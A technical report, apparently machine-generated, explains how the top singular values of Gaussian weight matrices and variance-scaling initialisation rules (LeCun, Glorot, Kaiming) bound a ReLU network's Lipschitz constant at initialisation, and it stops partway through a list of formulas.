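# How the largest singular values of Gaussian weight matrices bound a deep network's Lipschitz constant at initialisation

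## What is a Lipschitz bound, and why compute one before training?

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can stretch a change in its input. If a neural network has a Lipschitz constant of 10, moving its input by a distance of 0.01, from any starting point and in any direction, moves its output by at most 0.1. A Lipschitz bound is a proven upper limit on this constant. No efficient method is known for computing the constant of a general network, so people who want a guarantee use bounds. The simplest bound for a deep network is the product of the largest singular values of its layers' weight matrices.

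Before training, the weight matrices hold random numbers, usually Gaussian. Mathematicians understand the singular values of large Gaussian matrices well, so we can calculate the bound for an untrained network on paper from its layer sizes and the variance of its weights.

### The network

A fully connected network is a chain of layers in which every output of a layer depends on every input to it. Each layer multiplies its input vector h by a matrix W of weights and adds a vector b of biases. Every layer except the last then applies a fixed non-linear function, the activation, to each entry of the result. Much of the theory uses the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

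This report follows the notation of Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023) in *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks*. The network has d inputs, L hidden layers of N units each, and one output, so N is the width and L the depth. The first weight matrix, W₀, is N by d, the matrices between hidden layers are N by N, and the last, W_L, is a single row of N numbers. For 28 by 28 pixel greyscale images, d is 784.

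Training adjusts the weights and biases step by step to reduce the network's error on examples, so they need initial values. The weights cannot all start equal, because all units in a layer would then compute the same thing and receive the same corrections. The usual solution, random initialisation, draws each weight independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and a variance that depends on the layer's size, and sets the biases to zero.

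### Stretching in one dimension and in two

Formally, the Lipschitz constant of a function f is

Lip(f) = sup ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖, over all pairs x ≠ y,

where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length and "sup" is the supremum, the smallest number that no ratio exceeds. For a function of one variable the ratio is the steepness of the line through two points on the graph, so the constant is the steepest slope. ReLU has slope 0 or 1, and its constant is 1. The function x² has no Lipschitz constant on the whole line, since its slope grows without limit.

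The sigmoid, the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−t)), shows the difference between a Lipschitz constant and a Lipschitz bound. Its constant is 1/4, the slope at t = 0, where the function is steepest. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, point out that earlier work gave the constant as 1, including Scaman and Virmaux in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018). That value is a valid bound, though four times too large. This factor of four hardly matters for a single function, but across ten sigmoid layers it compounds to about a million.

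In more than one dimension, a function can stretch some directions more than others, and singular values measure this for a matrix. The matrix A with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) maps the unit circle to a tilted ellipse. The singular values of A are the lengths of the ellipse's half-axes, √45 ≈ 6.71 and √5 ≈ 2.24. A stretches the diagonal direction most, sending (1, 1) to (3, 9), which is √45 times as long. It sends the perpendicular vector (1, −1) to (3, −1), which is only √5 times as long. Testing only the coordinate axes would not show this difference, because A sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to vectors of length 5.

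Every matrix turns a sphere into an ellipsoid (possibly a flattened one). The matrix's top singular value, also called its operator norm or spectral norm, is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector.

The Lipschitz constant of a linear map with a bias, f(x) = Ax + b, is the top singular value of A. The bias cancels in the difference f(x) − f(y), which leaves A(x − y). Since x − y can point in any direction, the largest possible ratio of ‖A(x − y)‖ to ‖x − y‖ is this singular value. To find the Lipschitz constant of a network without activations, one could therefore simply multiply all its matrices together and compute the top singular value of the product.

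### The Jacobian and the activation masks

A smooth function is approximately linear near any point. The Jacobian is the matrix of that linear approximation, and its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes as input j changes. J(x) denotes the input-output Jacobian of the whole network at the input x. If the network has a single output, J(x) is one row of d numbers, its transpose is the gradient, and its largest singular value is the gradient's length.

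The Lipschitz constant of a network is the supremum of the top singular value of J(x) over all inputs where the network is differentiable. It is at least this large because, very close to x, the network stretches some direction by almost exactly the top singular value of J(x). It is no larger because the straight path from x to y can be divided into tiny steps, and if the network stretches no step by more than the supremum, it stretches the whole path by no more than that either. Scaman and Virmaux base the precise statement on Rademacher's theorem, under which a Lipschitz function is differentiable everywhere except on a set of zero volume.

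For a ReLU network one can write the Jacobian down. At a given input, some units of hidden layer k receive a positive number and pass it on unchanged. The others put out zero, and a small change does not get through them. The activation mask D_k(x) records this: it is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. A small change in the input first meets W₀, then the mask of the first hidden layer, then W₁, and so on to the output:

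J(x) = W_L D_L(x) ⋯ W₂ D₂(x) W₁ D₁(x) W₀

The biases affect the Jacobian only by helping to determine which units are on. The Jacobian stays constant as x moves until a unit switches on or off, so the network is piecewise linear.

Geuchen and colleagues give a small example showing that the formula can return a wrong gradient where a ReLU's input is exactly zero. Their network has two inputs, s and t, and three hidden units that compute ReLU(s − t), ReLU(t − s) and ReLU(2s − t). The output weights are −1, 1 and 1. The first two units together always contribute t − s, so the network computes s where 2s is greater than t, and t − s elsewhere. The gradients of these two pieces have lengths 1 and √2, so the Lipschitz constant is √2. At s = t = 1, the first two units have inputs of exactly zero, so the mask treats both as off and the formula omits their contribution. It returns the row (2, −1),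 which has length √5 and is not the network's gradient anywhere. This error does not invalidate an upper bound, because an overestimate of the Lipschitz constant is still an upper bound. The length of the gradient at any input where the network is differentiable gives a lower bound.

### Why people settle for bounds

The Lipschitz constant is the largest Jacobian norm over the linear pieces, but there are too many pieces to check one by one. In a network with one hidden layer and no more hidden units than inputs, a typical choice of first matrix makes every on-off pattern reachable, which gives about 10^15 patterns for 50 units. Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard even for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Their proof reduces a known NP-hard problem, minimising a concave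 quadratic function over a hypercube, to computing the Lipschitz constant of a suitably chosen network.

Later work has ruled out most ways of avoiding this difficulty. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) extended the result from Euclidean length to the other p-norms, which measure the size of a change differently (by the largest change in any single pixel, for instance). With two hidden layers, even approximating the constant to within a fixed factor is NP-hard. The number of linear pieces can grow like N^(Ld), which is 10^40 for d = 10, N = 100 and L = 2. Froese and colleagues showed that listing them all is essentially the best general method, under a standard assumption about running times, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The problem is tractable only for networks with very few inputs; Scaman and Virmaux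 could use a simple grid search for up to about five.

These results concern algorithms that must work for every possible choice of weights, including choices designed to be difficult. It is still possible to prove how large the Lipschitz constant is for almost all random draws of the weights, which is part of the reason to study untrained networks.

### Why the starting value matters

The oldest reason to compute a bound before training is practical, because a poor initialisation can make training fail. Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026), in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, describe how forward signals and backward gradients then either fade to nothing or grow until training becomes unstable. The Xavier and Kaiming schemes, two widely used recipes for the variance of the weights, exist to prevent this. The problem shows up in the network's Jacobian. In the experiments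 of *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which used ReLU-type networks of width 256, the norm of the Jacobian grew exponentially with depth when the weight variance was 4/N, shrank exponentially at 0.5/N, and grew more slowly than exponentially at 2/N. Networks whose Jacobian was unstable at the start did not reach useful accuracy after training.

Some theorists also use the Lipschitz constant at initialisation. In *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2026) review a line of work in which very wide networks, under a suitable scaling, stay so close to their initial weights that one can replace the network with its linear approximation around them. Training then amounts to regression with the neural tangent kernel, a fixed function of pairs of inputs that depends on the network at initialisation. Some proofs in this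 setting need the Lipschitz constant of the random network, as Dirksen, Finke and colleagues note in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025). Huang and Deng describe this setting as a "lazy" regime, in which the features a network computes hardly change. A network that learns new features leaves this regime, and its initial Lipschitz constant then constrains the trained network much less.

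In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for inputs that a network misclassifies because of a change too small for people to notice. In the usual formal version, an attacker looks for a perturbation of size at most ε that changes the predicted class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, still describe adversarial examples as a persistent failure of machine learning.

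A Lipschitz bound can show that small perturbations won't change a classifier's answer. Suppose the classifier scores the correct class at least 2 points above every other class, and each of those score differences has a Lipschitz constant of at most 10. Then no perturbation shorter than 0.2 can change the answer. Small bounds can therefore rule out adversarial examples, but large bounds do not show that any exist, as Szegedy and colleagues stressed when they computed bounds layer by layer. Researchers use random networks as a simplified model in which they can prove results about adversarial perturbations.

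### Worst case and average

A Lipschitz constant describes the worst case twice over, once across directions and once across inputs. Either can be far from what usually happens.

At a fixed input, the output of a single-output network changes fastest along the gradient. Along a random direction, the root-mean-square rate of change is smaller by a factor of √d, where d is the input dimension. For a 784-pixel image, that factor is 28. The gap is this large because the dimension is high. It was mild for the 2 by 2 matrix above, whose worst stretch is 6.71 and whose root-mean-square stretch over all directions is exactly 5. In the digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, adversarial changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to zero. With random noise of size 1, which left the digits hardly readable, the network still classified 51% of them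 correctly.

The other gap is between inputs. In the example with inputs s and t, the gradient has length 1 on one half of the plane and √2 on the other, so the average over inputs spread evenly in all directions is about 1.21. If all the data lay in the first half, measuring only at data points would give 1. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, therefore record both the average Jacobian norm over a sample of inputs and the largest norm in the sample, which is a lower bound on the true constant. The average can be much smaller than the largest norm, and they warn that it cannot support claims about the Lipschitz constant on its own.

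When the weights are random, the Lipschitz constant is random too. A Gaussian weight can take any value, so no finite bound holds for every draw of the weights. The theorems therefore give upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant that hold with high probability over the weights. Such a bound covers every input and every direction, for all but a small fraction of the networks that the initialisation could produce.

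## How large is the top singular value of a Gaussian matrix?

Let G be an m × n matrix whose entries are independent standard Gaussians (mean 0, variance 1). Its top singular value is the greatest length to which it stretches any unit vector, and this is close to √m + √n. If we choose a unit vector before drawing G, then G almost always stretches it to a length close to √m. For a 1024 × 1024 matrix, the top singular value is about 64, and the fixed vector's length after stretching is about 32.

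Each layer contributes the top singular value of its weight matrix to the product bound. An m × n Gaussian weight matrix with entries of variance σ² is σ times a standard Gaussian matrix G, so it is enough to understand the top singular value of G, written s_max(G). Since s_max(G) is about √m + √n, the top singular value of the weight matrix is about σ(√m + √n).

### A fixed direction and the best direction

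For a fixed unit vector u, entry i of Gu is the dot product of row i with u. This is a sum of independent Gaussian numbers, so it is Gaussian too, with variance u₁² + … + u_n² = 1. The rows are independent, so Gu is a list of m independent standard Gaussian numbers. Lu shows in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) that the squared length of Gu has mean m and variance 2m. The length is therefore close to √m regardless of the number of columns, and at m = 1024 its standard deviation is about 0.7.

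The number of columns n affects the typical stretch ‖Gu‖ only when we choose the unit vector u after seeing G. When m = 1, G is a single row of n numbers. A fixed u then gives a single standard Gaussian number, with a typical size of 1, but choosing u along the row gives the row's full length, about √n. When n = 1, G is a single column and the only unit vectors are 1 and −1. Both give the same stretch, about √m, so choosing u after seeing G makes no difference.

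If G is 1024 by 1024 and u points along its first row, the first entry of Gu is about 32. The other 1023 entries behave as they would for a fixed vector and have a combined length of about 32, so Gu has length √(32² + 32²) ≈ 45. G stretches a direction partly aligned with many rows even more. Power iteration finds such directions by starting with a random vector and repeatedly multiplying by G, then by Gᵀ, and rescaling the result to length 1. Each round strengthens the components that G stretches most. The stretch is about 32 for the initial vector, reaches about 51, 55 and 58 after one, two and three rounds, and climbs slowly towards 64.

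The gain from searching over directions is of order √n, by a rough counting argument. The number of clearly different directions in n dimensions grows exponentially with n, while the chance that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds s falls like exp(−s²/2). The largest of exponentially many such variables is therefore of order √n.

### The net argument

The net argument turns this count into a proof. *Non-asymptotic theory of random matrices* (Rudelson and Vershynin, 2010) sketches the argument for square matrices, and *A Refined Non-asymptotic Tail Bound of Sub-Gaussian Matrix* (Gao and Zhang, 2019) extends it to rectangular ones. For Gaussian entries, the argument is as follows.

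1. The top singular value is the largest value of vᵀGu over all unit vectors u in n dimensions and v in m dimensions. For a given u, the best v points along Gu, and vᵀGu is then the length of Gu.
2. For one fixed pair, vᵀGu is the sum of all the terms v_i u_j G_ij. This is a Gaussian number with variance 1, so it exceeds s with probability at most exp(−s²/2).
3. There are infinitely many pairs, so we replace each sphere by a finite set of points. Choose unit vectors one at a time, each at least 1/2 away from all the earlier ones, until there is no room for another. Every unit vector now lies within 1/2 of a chosen point, and such a set is called a net. Balls of radius 1/4 around the chosen points do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 5/4. Comparing volumes shows that the net has at most 5ⁿ points. The net for v has at most 5ᵐ.
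4. Let u be the direction that G stretches most, and u′ the nearest point of the net. The difference u − u′ has length at most 1/2, so G stretches it to at most half of s_max. The length of Gu′ is therefore still at least half of s_max. Moving v to a net point loses at most another half, so s_max is at most four times the largest vᵀGu over pairs of net points.
5. There are at most 5^(m+n) such pairs. The probability that any of them exceeds s is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, 5^(m+n) exp(−s²/2). This becomes small once s passes 1.8√(m + n), so s_max is very unlikely to be much above 7.2√(m + n).

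This has the right order, since √(m + n) is always between 71% and 100% of √m + √n, but the constant is too large. For the 1024 by 1024 matrix, the argument gives about 325, five times the true value, and an error like this compounds across layers.

Finer nets help only partly. Lu uses one to show that a tall matrix stretches every direction by nearly the same factor, but the condition on the number of rows is demanding. For a matrix with 100 columns, it requires about 1.5 million rows to guarantee, with 99% probability, that all stretch factors lie within 10% of √m. The sharper Gaussian results below give the same guarantee with about 17,600 rows.

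The advantage of the net argument is its generality. Only the second step uses the Gaussian distribution, and a similar estimate holds for any sub-Gaussian entries. Sub-Gaussian distributions, which include all bounded ones, have tails that fall at least as fast as a Gaussian's.

### The spectrum and its edge

To find the right constant, it helps to look at all the singular values together. Take m ≥ n, so that G has n of them (otherwise transpose the matrix, which leaves its top singular value unchanged). The Marchenko–Pastur law describes the histogram of the squared singular values divided by m. As m and n grow with n/m approaching a number y between 0 and 1, the histogram approaches the density

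Let W be a p × n matrix with independent standard Gaussian entries. As p and n grow with p/n → y, where 0 < y ≤ 1, the distribution of the eigenvalues of WWᵀ/n converges to the Marchenko–Pastur law, which has density √((b − x)(x − a)) / (2πxy) for a ≤ x ≤ b, where a = (1 − √y)² and b = (1 + √y)².

In the original units, the singular values fill the interval from √m − √n to √m + √n. The upper end is the edge of the spectrum. For a matrix with 10,000 rows and 100 columns, the interval runs from 90 to 110, so the matrix multiplies every vector's length by roughly 100. For a square matrix, the interval runs from 0 to 2√m.

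This picture also explains why G stretches the best direction more than a fixed one. The squared stretch of a unit vector is a weighted average of the squared singular values, and a singular value gets more weight the more closely the vector lines up with its direction. A vector chosen independently of G tends to line up with no direction more than another, so its squared stretch is roughly the plain average. The squared singular values add up to the sum of the squared entries, which is about mn, so their plain average is about m and the vector is stretched by about √m. For the best vector, all the weight is on the largest singular value, so the stretch equals that value.

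By the Marchenko–Pastur law, about 38 of the 1024 singular values of a 1024 by 1024 Gaussian matrix lie within 10% of the upper edge of the spectrum. A large top singular value is therefore normal for a random matrix and doesn't come from one unusual direction.

The law concerns proportions, however. A handful of singular values far above the edge would not change the limiting histogram, and the product bound depends on the single largest one. The Bai–Yin law closes this gap. Suppose the entries are independent copies of a random number with mean 0, variance 1 and a finite fourth moment (the average of its fourth power). Then, as m and n grow with n/m approaching y,

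s_max(G)/√m → 1 + √y almost surely.

Rudelson and Vershynin note that the ratio is almost surely unbounded if the entries don't have a finite fourth moment. A standard Gaussian variable has fourth moment 3, so the law applies to Gaussian weights.

### Gordon's inequality and the comparison argument

A limit theorem makes no promise about a matrix of a particular size. For Gaussian entries there is a result without this drawback, Gordon's inequality:

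E[s_max(G)] ≤ √m + √n,

where E denotes the average over random draws. It holds for every m and n and contains no unspecified constant. Vershynin (2012), in *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices*, remarks that the Gaussian model is the only one with an exact result of this kind. His proof, which he takes from a survey by Kenneth Davidson and Stanisław Szarek, avoids nets altogether. It compares the difficult maximum with an easy one.

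The difficult maximum is s_max(G), the maximum of X(u, v) = vᵀGu over all pairs of unit vectors u and v. The easy maximum is that of Y(u, v) = g·u + h·v over the same pairs, where the n entries of g and the m entries of h are all independent standard Gaussians. Y is largest when u points along g and v points along h, so its maximum is the length of g plus the length of h. The average lengths are at most √n and √m.

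It remains to show that the expected maximum of X is at most that of Y. By Slepian's inequality, in the form that Vershynin uses, it is enough to show that the mean squared difference between any two values of X is at most the mean squared difference between the corresponding values of Y. Roughly, a random landscape whose heights differ more from place to place has higher peaks.

For two pairs (u, v) and (u′, v′), let p = u·u′ and q = v·v′. The mean squared difference is 2 − 2pq for X and 4 − 2p − 2q for Y. The second minus the first is 2(1 − p)(1 − q). Since p and q are cosines, neither exceeds 1, so this difference is never negative and Gordon's inequality follows.

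The bound from this argument is nearly tight. At m = n = 1024, g and h each have an average length between 31.98 and 32 by Lu's estimates, so the average maximum of Y is almost exactly 64, while the average of s_max is about 63.7.

### Why a single draw stays close to the average

A guarantee for one network also needs a limit on how far a single draw can stray from the average, which Gaussian concentration provides. If a function f of independent standard Gaussian variables has Lipschitz constant K, then f exceeds its mean by t or more with probability at most exp(−t²/(2K²)), regardless of the number of variables. Mourtada (2026), in *Quantitative characterization of Gaussian small ball probabilities*, attributes this theorem to Tsirelson, Ibragimov and Sudakov.

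As a function of the mn entries of G, the top singular value s_max has Lipschitz constant 1. This constant concerns changes in the weights, unlike the network's Lipschitz constant. Adding a matrix E to G raises s_max by at most s_max(E), because for every unit vector u, the length of (G + E)u is at most the length of Gu plus the length of Eu. Swapping G and G + E in this argument shows that s_max also falls by at most s_max(E). The square of s_max(E) is at most the sum of the squared singular values of E, which equals the sum of the squared entries of E. The change in s_max is therefore at most the Euclidean length of the change in the entries.

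Together with Gordon's inequality, this gives a tail bound for every t ≥ 0:

P(s_max(G) > √m + √n + t) ≤ exp(−t²/2).

*Stable and Online Algorithms for Random Matrix Discrepancy* (2026) uses the bound in this one-sided form. Many texts, including Vershynin's, give the probability as 2exp(−t²/2) because their version also covers the event that the smallest singular value falls below √m − √n − t.

The top singular value s_max varies by only about 1, even though it depends on a million random numbers, because each entry has very little influence. If u and v are the unit vectors that attain the maximum, a small change in G_ij changes s_max by v_i u_j times as much. The squares of these influences add up to 1, so in a 1024 by 1024 matrix a typical influence is about 1/1024.

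For large t, the tail bound has the right form, because the top singular value s_max is at least the absolute value of any single entry, and each entry has a Gaussian tail. Rudelson and Vershynin therefore attribute very large values of s_max to single large entries.

s_max is far less likely to be very small than very large. For an n by n matrix, Mourtada shows that s_max exceeds 4√n with probability exp(−n) and falls below √n/4 with probability exp(−n²), up to constant factors in the exponents. One exceptional row or entry is enough to make s_max too large, but making it too small takes an unusual combination of all n² entries, because the matrix must not stretch any direction by much. So redrawing a wide network's weights with the same variance will practically never give a much smaller product bound.

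### Tracy–Widom fluctuations

For small deviations the concentration bound is far too cautious. The two-sided version is even empty for t below about 1.18, where 2exp(−t²/2) is greater than 1. The actual fluctuations follow the Tracy–Widom law, which Johansson and Johnstone established for the top singular value of Gaussian matrices. It concerns the square of s_max. Define

μ = (√m + √n)² and τ = (√m + √n)(1/√m + 1/√n)^(1/3).

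As m and n grow in proportion, the distribution of (s_max² − μ)/τ approaches a fixed distribution with mean −1.21 and standard deviation 1.27. The mean is negative, so s_max usually lies slightly below the edge. The distribution has a longer tail above than below. For a square n by n matrix, the standard deviation of s_max is about 0.8/n^(1/6), which shrinks slowly as the matrix grows.

Ma (2012), in *Accuracy of the Tracy-Widom limits for the extreme eigenvalues*, found that subtracting 1/2 from both m and n in the formulas for μ and τ makes the Tracy–Widom limit more accurate for matrices of finite size. The error then shrinks like the smaller dimension to the power −2/3, compared with −1/3 for Johnstone's original constants, which subtract 1 from only one dimension. Ma's theorem leaves out square matrices, but his simulations show the same accuracy for them. He drew 40,000 matrices of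 each size. Of the 100 by 100 matrices, 4.9% exceeded the value that the Tracy–Widom law predicts 5% will exceed, and even of the 2 by 2 matrices, 4.7% did. The lower tail converges more slowly. At size 100 by 100, 0.7% of the draws fell below the value that should have 1% below it.

The upper tail of the Tracy–Widom distribution falls like exp(−cx^(3/2)) for some constant c, while the concentration bound falls like exp(−t²/2). Rudelson and Vershynin explain that the two describe different events, since small excesses over the edge involve the whole matrix and large ones come from single entries.

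### A 1024 by 1024 layer

The table shows each result for m = n = 1024. The right-hand column uses entries of variance 2/1024, the Kaiming choice for a layer with 1024 inputs. Compared with entries of variance 1, this multiplies every singular value by √(2/1024) ≈ 0.0442.

| Quantity | Entry variance 1 | Entry variance 2/1024 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical stretch of a fixed unit vector | 32 | 1.41 |
| Gordon's limit on the average of s_max | 64 | 2.83 |
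| Average of s_max by the Tracy–Widom law | 63.7 | 2.82 |
| Middle 98% of draws by the Tracy–Widom law | 63.2 to 64.4 | 2.79 to 2.85 |
| Level that s_max exceeds with probability at most 1.1%, by the tail bound | 67 | 2.96 |
| Approximate limit from the net argument | 325 | 14.4 |

Concentration alone implies that s_max lies within 2.72 of its average with at least 95% probability, or within 0.12 after scaling the entries to variance 2/1024. The Tracy–Widom law gives a standard deviation of only 0.25, or 0.011 after scaling. Before scaling, about 15% of draws exceed 64.

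The scaled value 2.83 is √(2/N) times 2√N, which equals 2√2 for every N by N matrix. Only the fluctuations depend on the width. By the tail bound, the scaled top singular value exceeds 2√2 by ε or more with probability at most exp(−Nε²/4). For ε = 0.1 this bound is 7.7% at width 1024 and about 0.004% at width 4096, so for layers of ordinary size one can treat the top singular value as a known number.

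### Uniform, truncated and heavy-tailed weights

Some software draws the initial weights from a uniform distribution, or from a Gaussian truncated at two standard deviations. If the variance is the same as for an ordinary Gaussian, the top singular value has the same limit, because both distributions are bounded and so meet the fourth-moment condition of the Bai–Yin law.

The top singular value is the maximum of the sum vᵀGu over unit vectors u and v. When no entry of G is enormous, the maximizing u and v are spread over all the coordinates, so no single term v_i u_j G_ij matters much. By the central limit theorem, the sum is then approximately Gaussian, with a variance that depends only on the variance of the entries. This argument is heuristic because the maximizing u and v depend on G, but the theorems confirm its conclusion.

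Truncated Gaussian weights meet the equal-variance condition only if they are rescaled, because truncating a standard Gaussian at two standard deviations reduces its variance to 0.774. If the software does not rescale the weights, the top singular value of a 1024 by 1024 matrix drops from 64 to about 56.

Heavy-tailed weights behave differently. Ding and Yang (2016), in *A necessary and sufficient condition for edge universality*, determined where the boundary lies for matrices whose dimensions grow in proportion. The Tracy–Widom law holds at the upper edge if and only if

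s⁴ P(|G_ij| ≥ s) → 0 as s → ∞.

The fourth power comes from counting entries. An n by n matrix has n² entries, and the edge is of order √n. The expected number of entries with absolute value at least √n is n² P(|G_ij| ≥ √n), which is the expression above with s = √n. If this number doesn't shrink to zero as n grows, large matrices still have a non-negligible probability of containing an entry as large as the edge. Since s_max is at least as large as every entry in absolute value, such an entry can push s_max past the edge.

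This condition is slightly weaker than a finite fourth moment. Ding and Yang give the example of a density that falls like 1/(x⁵ log x), for which the fourth moment is infinite but the Tracy–Widom law still holds. The Bai–Yin law fails for this density because it requires almost sure convergence along an infinite sequence of growing matrices, and huge entries keep appearing in that sequence. In any one large matrix from this distribution, the top singular value is still close to the edge with high probability.

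A Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom is well past the boundary. Its variance is finite, so we can rescale the entries to variance 1, and the matrix still stretches a fixed unit vector by a root-mean-square factor of √m. But in half of all 1024 by 1024 draws, the largest entry exceeds about 86, which is more than the Gaussian edge of 64. The largest of a million standard Gaussian entries is about 5.

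All of this assumes that every entry has the same distribution. *Spectral norm of matrices with independent entries up to polyloglog* (2025) describes that case as well understood and studies matrices whose entries have unequal variances, where even the Gaussian theory is recent. An inequality of Latała, quoted by Rudelson and Vershynin, gives the right order in many such cases. It bounds the average of s_max, up to a constant factor, by the sum of three terms: the largest root-mean-square length of any row, the largest root-mean-square length of any column, and the fourth root of the sum of the entries' fourth moments. For standard Gaussian entries, these terms are √n, √m and (3mn)^(1/4).

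## How does variance scaling set the gain of each layer?

The top singular value of a Gaussian weight matrix is proportional to the standard deviation of its entries, so choosing the variance also fixes the layer's factor in the product bound. People usually choose the variance by rules designed to keep signals at a steady size as they pass through the layers, rather than to control the top singular value.

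### Signal size before and after the ReLU

Take a layer with n inputs and m outputs, so that its fan-in is n and its fan-out is m. Its weights are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance v, its biases are zero, and it receives a fixed vector h. Before the ReLU, each output (an entry of Wh, where W is the weight matrix) is a Gaussian number with mean 0 and variance v‖h‖². Adding up the m squared outputs gives

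E‖Wh‖² = mv ‖h‖².

The ReLU then sets the negative outputs to zero. Each output is as likely to be negative as positive, with the same distribution of sizes either way, so the ReLU removes half of the expected squared length:

E‖ReLU(Wh)‖² = (mv/2) ‖h‖².

The layer's typical gain is therefore √(mv/2), where typical gain means the root-mean-square factor by which the layer changes the length of a fixed vector. In a square layer (m = n), the variance v = 2/n makes the typical gain exactly 1. The matrix lengthens a fixed vector by a factor of about √2, and the ReLU shortens the result by about the same factor.

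A single draw stays close to this average if the layer is wide. The squared length after the ReLU has a relative standard deviation of √(5/m), which is 7% for 1024 outputs. Arpit and Bengio (2019), in *The Benefits of Over-parameterization at Initialization in Deep ReLU Networks*, proved a bound on the deviation for any width. For 1024 outputs, the squared length has at most a 6% chance of missing its expected value by more than 20%.

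The typical gain also applies to a small change δ in the input. The layer turns δ into DWδ, where D is the activation mask at h. Reversing the sign of one row of W switches the corresponding unit between on and off, but does not change the square of the row's product with δ. A row and its negative are equally likely, so on average the mask removes half of the squared length of Wδ, whatever the direction of δ.

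### The LeCun, Glorot and Kaiming rules

The oldest of the three common rules, from *Efficient Backprop* (Le Cun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998), sets v = 1/n. Each pre-activation then has a variance equal to the mean square of the layer's inputs. The rule assumes that the activation roughly preserves this variance. The paper's recommended activation, 1.7159 tanh(2x/3), does so for signals of variance 1. The ReLU doesn't preserve it, so a square ReLU layer has a typical gain of 1/√2 under this rule.

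Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, added a condition for the backward pass. During training, the derivatives of the error with respect to each unit travel from the output back towards the input, and each layer multiplies them by the transpose of its weight matrix. Each of the n resulting numbers is a sum of m terms, so keeping their variance steady requires mv = 1. The forward condition is nv = 1. The two conflict unless m = n, so Glorot and Bengio proposed a compromise:

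v = 2/(m + n).

This is Glorot initialisation, also called Xavier initialisation. Its derivation treats the activation as linear with slope 1, which is reasonable for tanh near zero.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) repeated the argument for the ReLU in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*. Because the ReLU halves the mean square, the forward condition becomes nv/2 = 1, which gives the Kaiming variance v = 2/n. They assumed that a layer's inputs are independent and identically distributed. The calculation above, like a lemma that Arpit and Bengio prove, does not need this assumption because it holds for every fixed h.

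A missing factor of √2 matters little in one layer but compounds with depth. He and colleagues compared their rule, the Kaiming variance, with the forward version of Glorot's, v = 1/n, which shrinks the signal 2,048-fold over 22 layers and about 33,000-fold over 30. In a 14-layer network the choice made almost no difference to accuracy, with a top-1 error of 33.82% under the Kaiming variance and 33.90% under v = 1/n. A 22-layer image classifier trained under both rules, but its error began to fall earlier under the Kaiming variance. A 30-layer network learned only under the Kaiming variance, because with v = 1/n its gradients vanished and training stalled.

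Before these rules spread, many people gave every weight a standard deviation of 0.01 regardless of layer size. He et al. calculated the effect on a network with ten convolutional layers, where each output depends on a small patch of the image and the fan-in is the number of values in that patch. The appropriate standard deviations ranged from 0.059 in the narrowest layers to 0.021 in the widest. With 0.01 everywhere, the gradient reaching the second layer from the tenth is about 17,000 times smaller than it should be.

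He et al. used a standard deviation of 0.01 in the first two fully connected layers, although their rule gives 0.022 for a fan-in of 4096. They chose the smaller value because their input pixels ranged from about −128 to 128, and a network that preserves signal size would have passed such large numbers on to the output, where they could cause an overflow. In a layer with 4096 inputs and outputs, the smaller standard deviation lowers the top singular value from 2.83 to 1.28.

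### Fan-in and fan-out

Kaiming initialisation preserves the length of a signal only in square layers. With v = 2/n, the typical gain is √(m/n), so a layer that expands 256 units to 1024 doubles the length. The mean square per unit stays the same because the squared length and the number of units both grow fourfold.

Many proofs instead use the fan-out variant, v = 2/m, which makes the typical gain 1 in a layer of any shape. Geuchen and colleagues use it because preserving the expected squared length of each layer's input slightly simplifies the proofs.

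In the backward pass the roles are reversed, so v = 2/n preserves the length of the gradient and v = 2/m preserves its mean square per unit. The documentation for PyTorch's *torch.nn.init* (2019) recommends fan-in for preserving magnitudes in the forward pass and fan-out for the backward pass, while Arpit and Bengio recommend the opposite. The recommendations differ because PyTorch's applies to the size of individual entries and Arpit and Bengio's applies to the length of whole vectors. The two coincide in a square layer, so Arpit and Bengio advise keeping the widths of neighbouring layers similar.

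Either convention, fan-in or fan-out, works for training, and every network in the experiments by Kaiming He and colleagues converged under both. They point out that the mismatch does not compound, because the fan-out of one layer is the fan-in of the next. When we multiply the ratios m/n along a chain of fully connected layers, the intermediate widths cancel, leaving only the ratio of the last width to the first.

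The same cancellation converts results from one convention to the other. Compared with the fan-out variant, Kaiming initialisation multiplies the first weight matrix by √(N/d) and the output row by √(2/N), and leaves the square matrices in between unchanged. With zero biases, this rescaling multiplies the network's output and its Lipschitz constant by √(2/d). Geuchen and colleagues give the factor as 1/√d, which is exact if the output weights have variance 1/N. That variance is arguably more natural than 2/N, since no ReLU follows the output layer.

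A programmer can also swap the conventions by accident. PyTorch's routines assume that the rows of a stored weight matrix correspond to outputs. If a program stores the transpose, the routines use the fan-out as the fan-in, so the PyTorch documentation tells users to pass in the transpose of the stored matrix. For a layer that contracts 1024 units to 256, the mistake doubles every weight and therefore the top singular value.

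### The top singular value under each rule

The worst-case gain of a layer is the top singular value of its weight matrix, which for Gaussian weights is close to √v(√m + √n). Inserting each variance gives

- LeCun: 1 + √(m/n)
- Glorot: √2 (√m + √n)/√(m + n)
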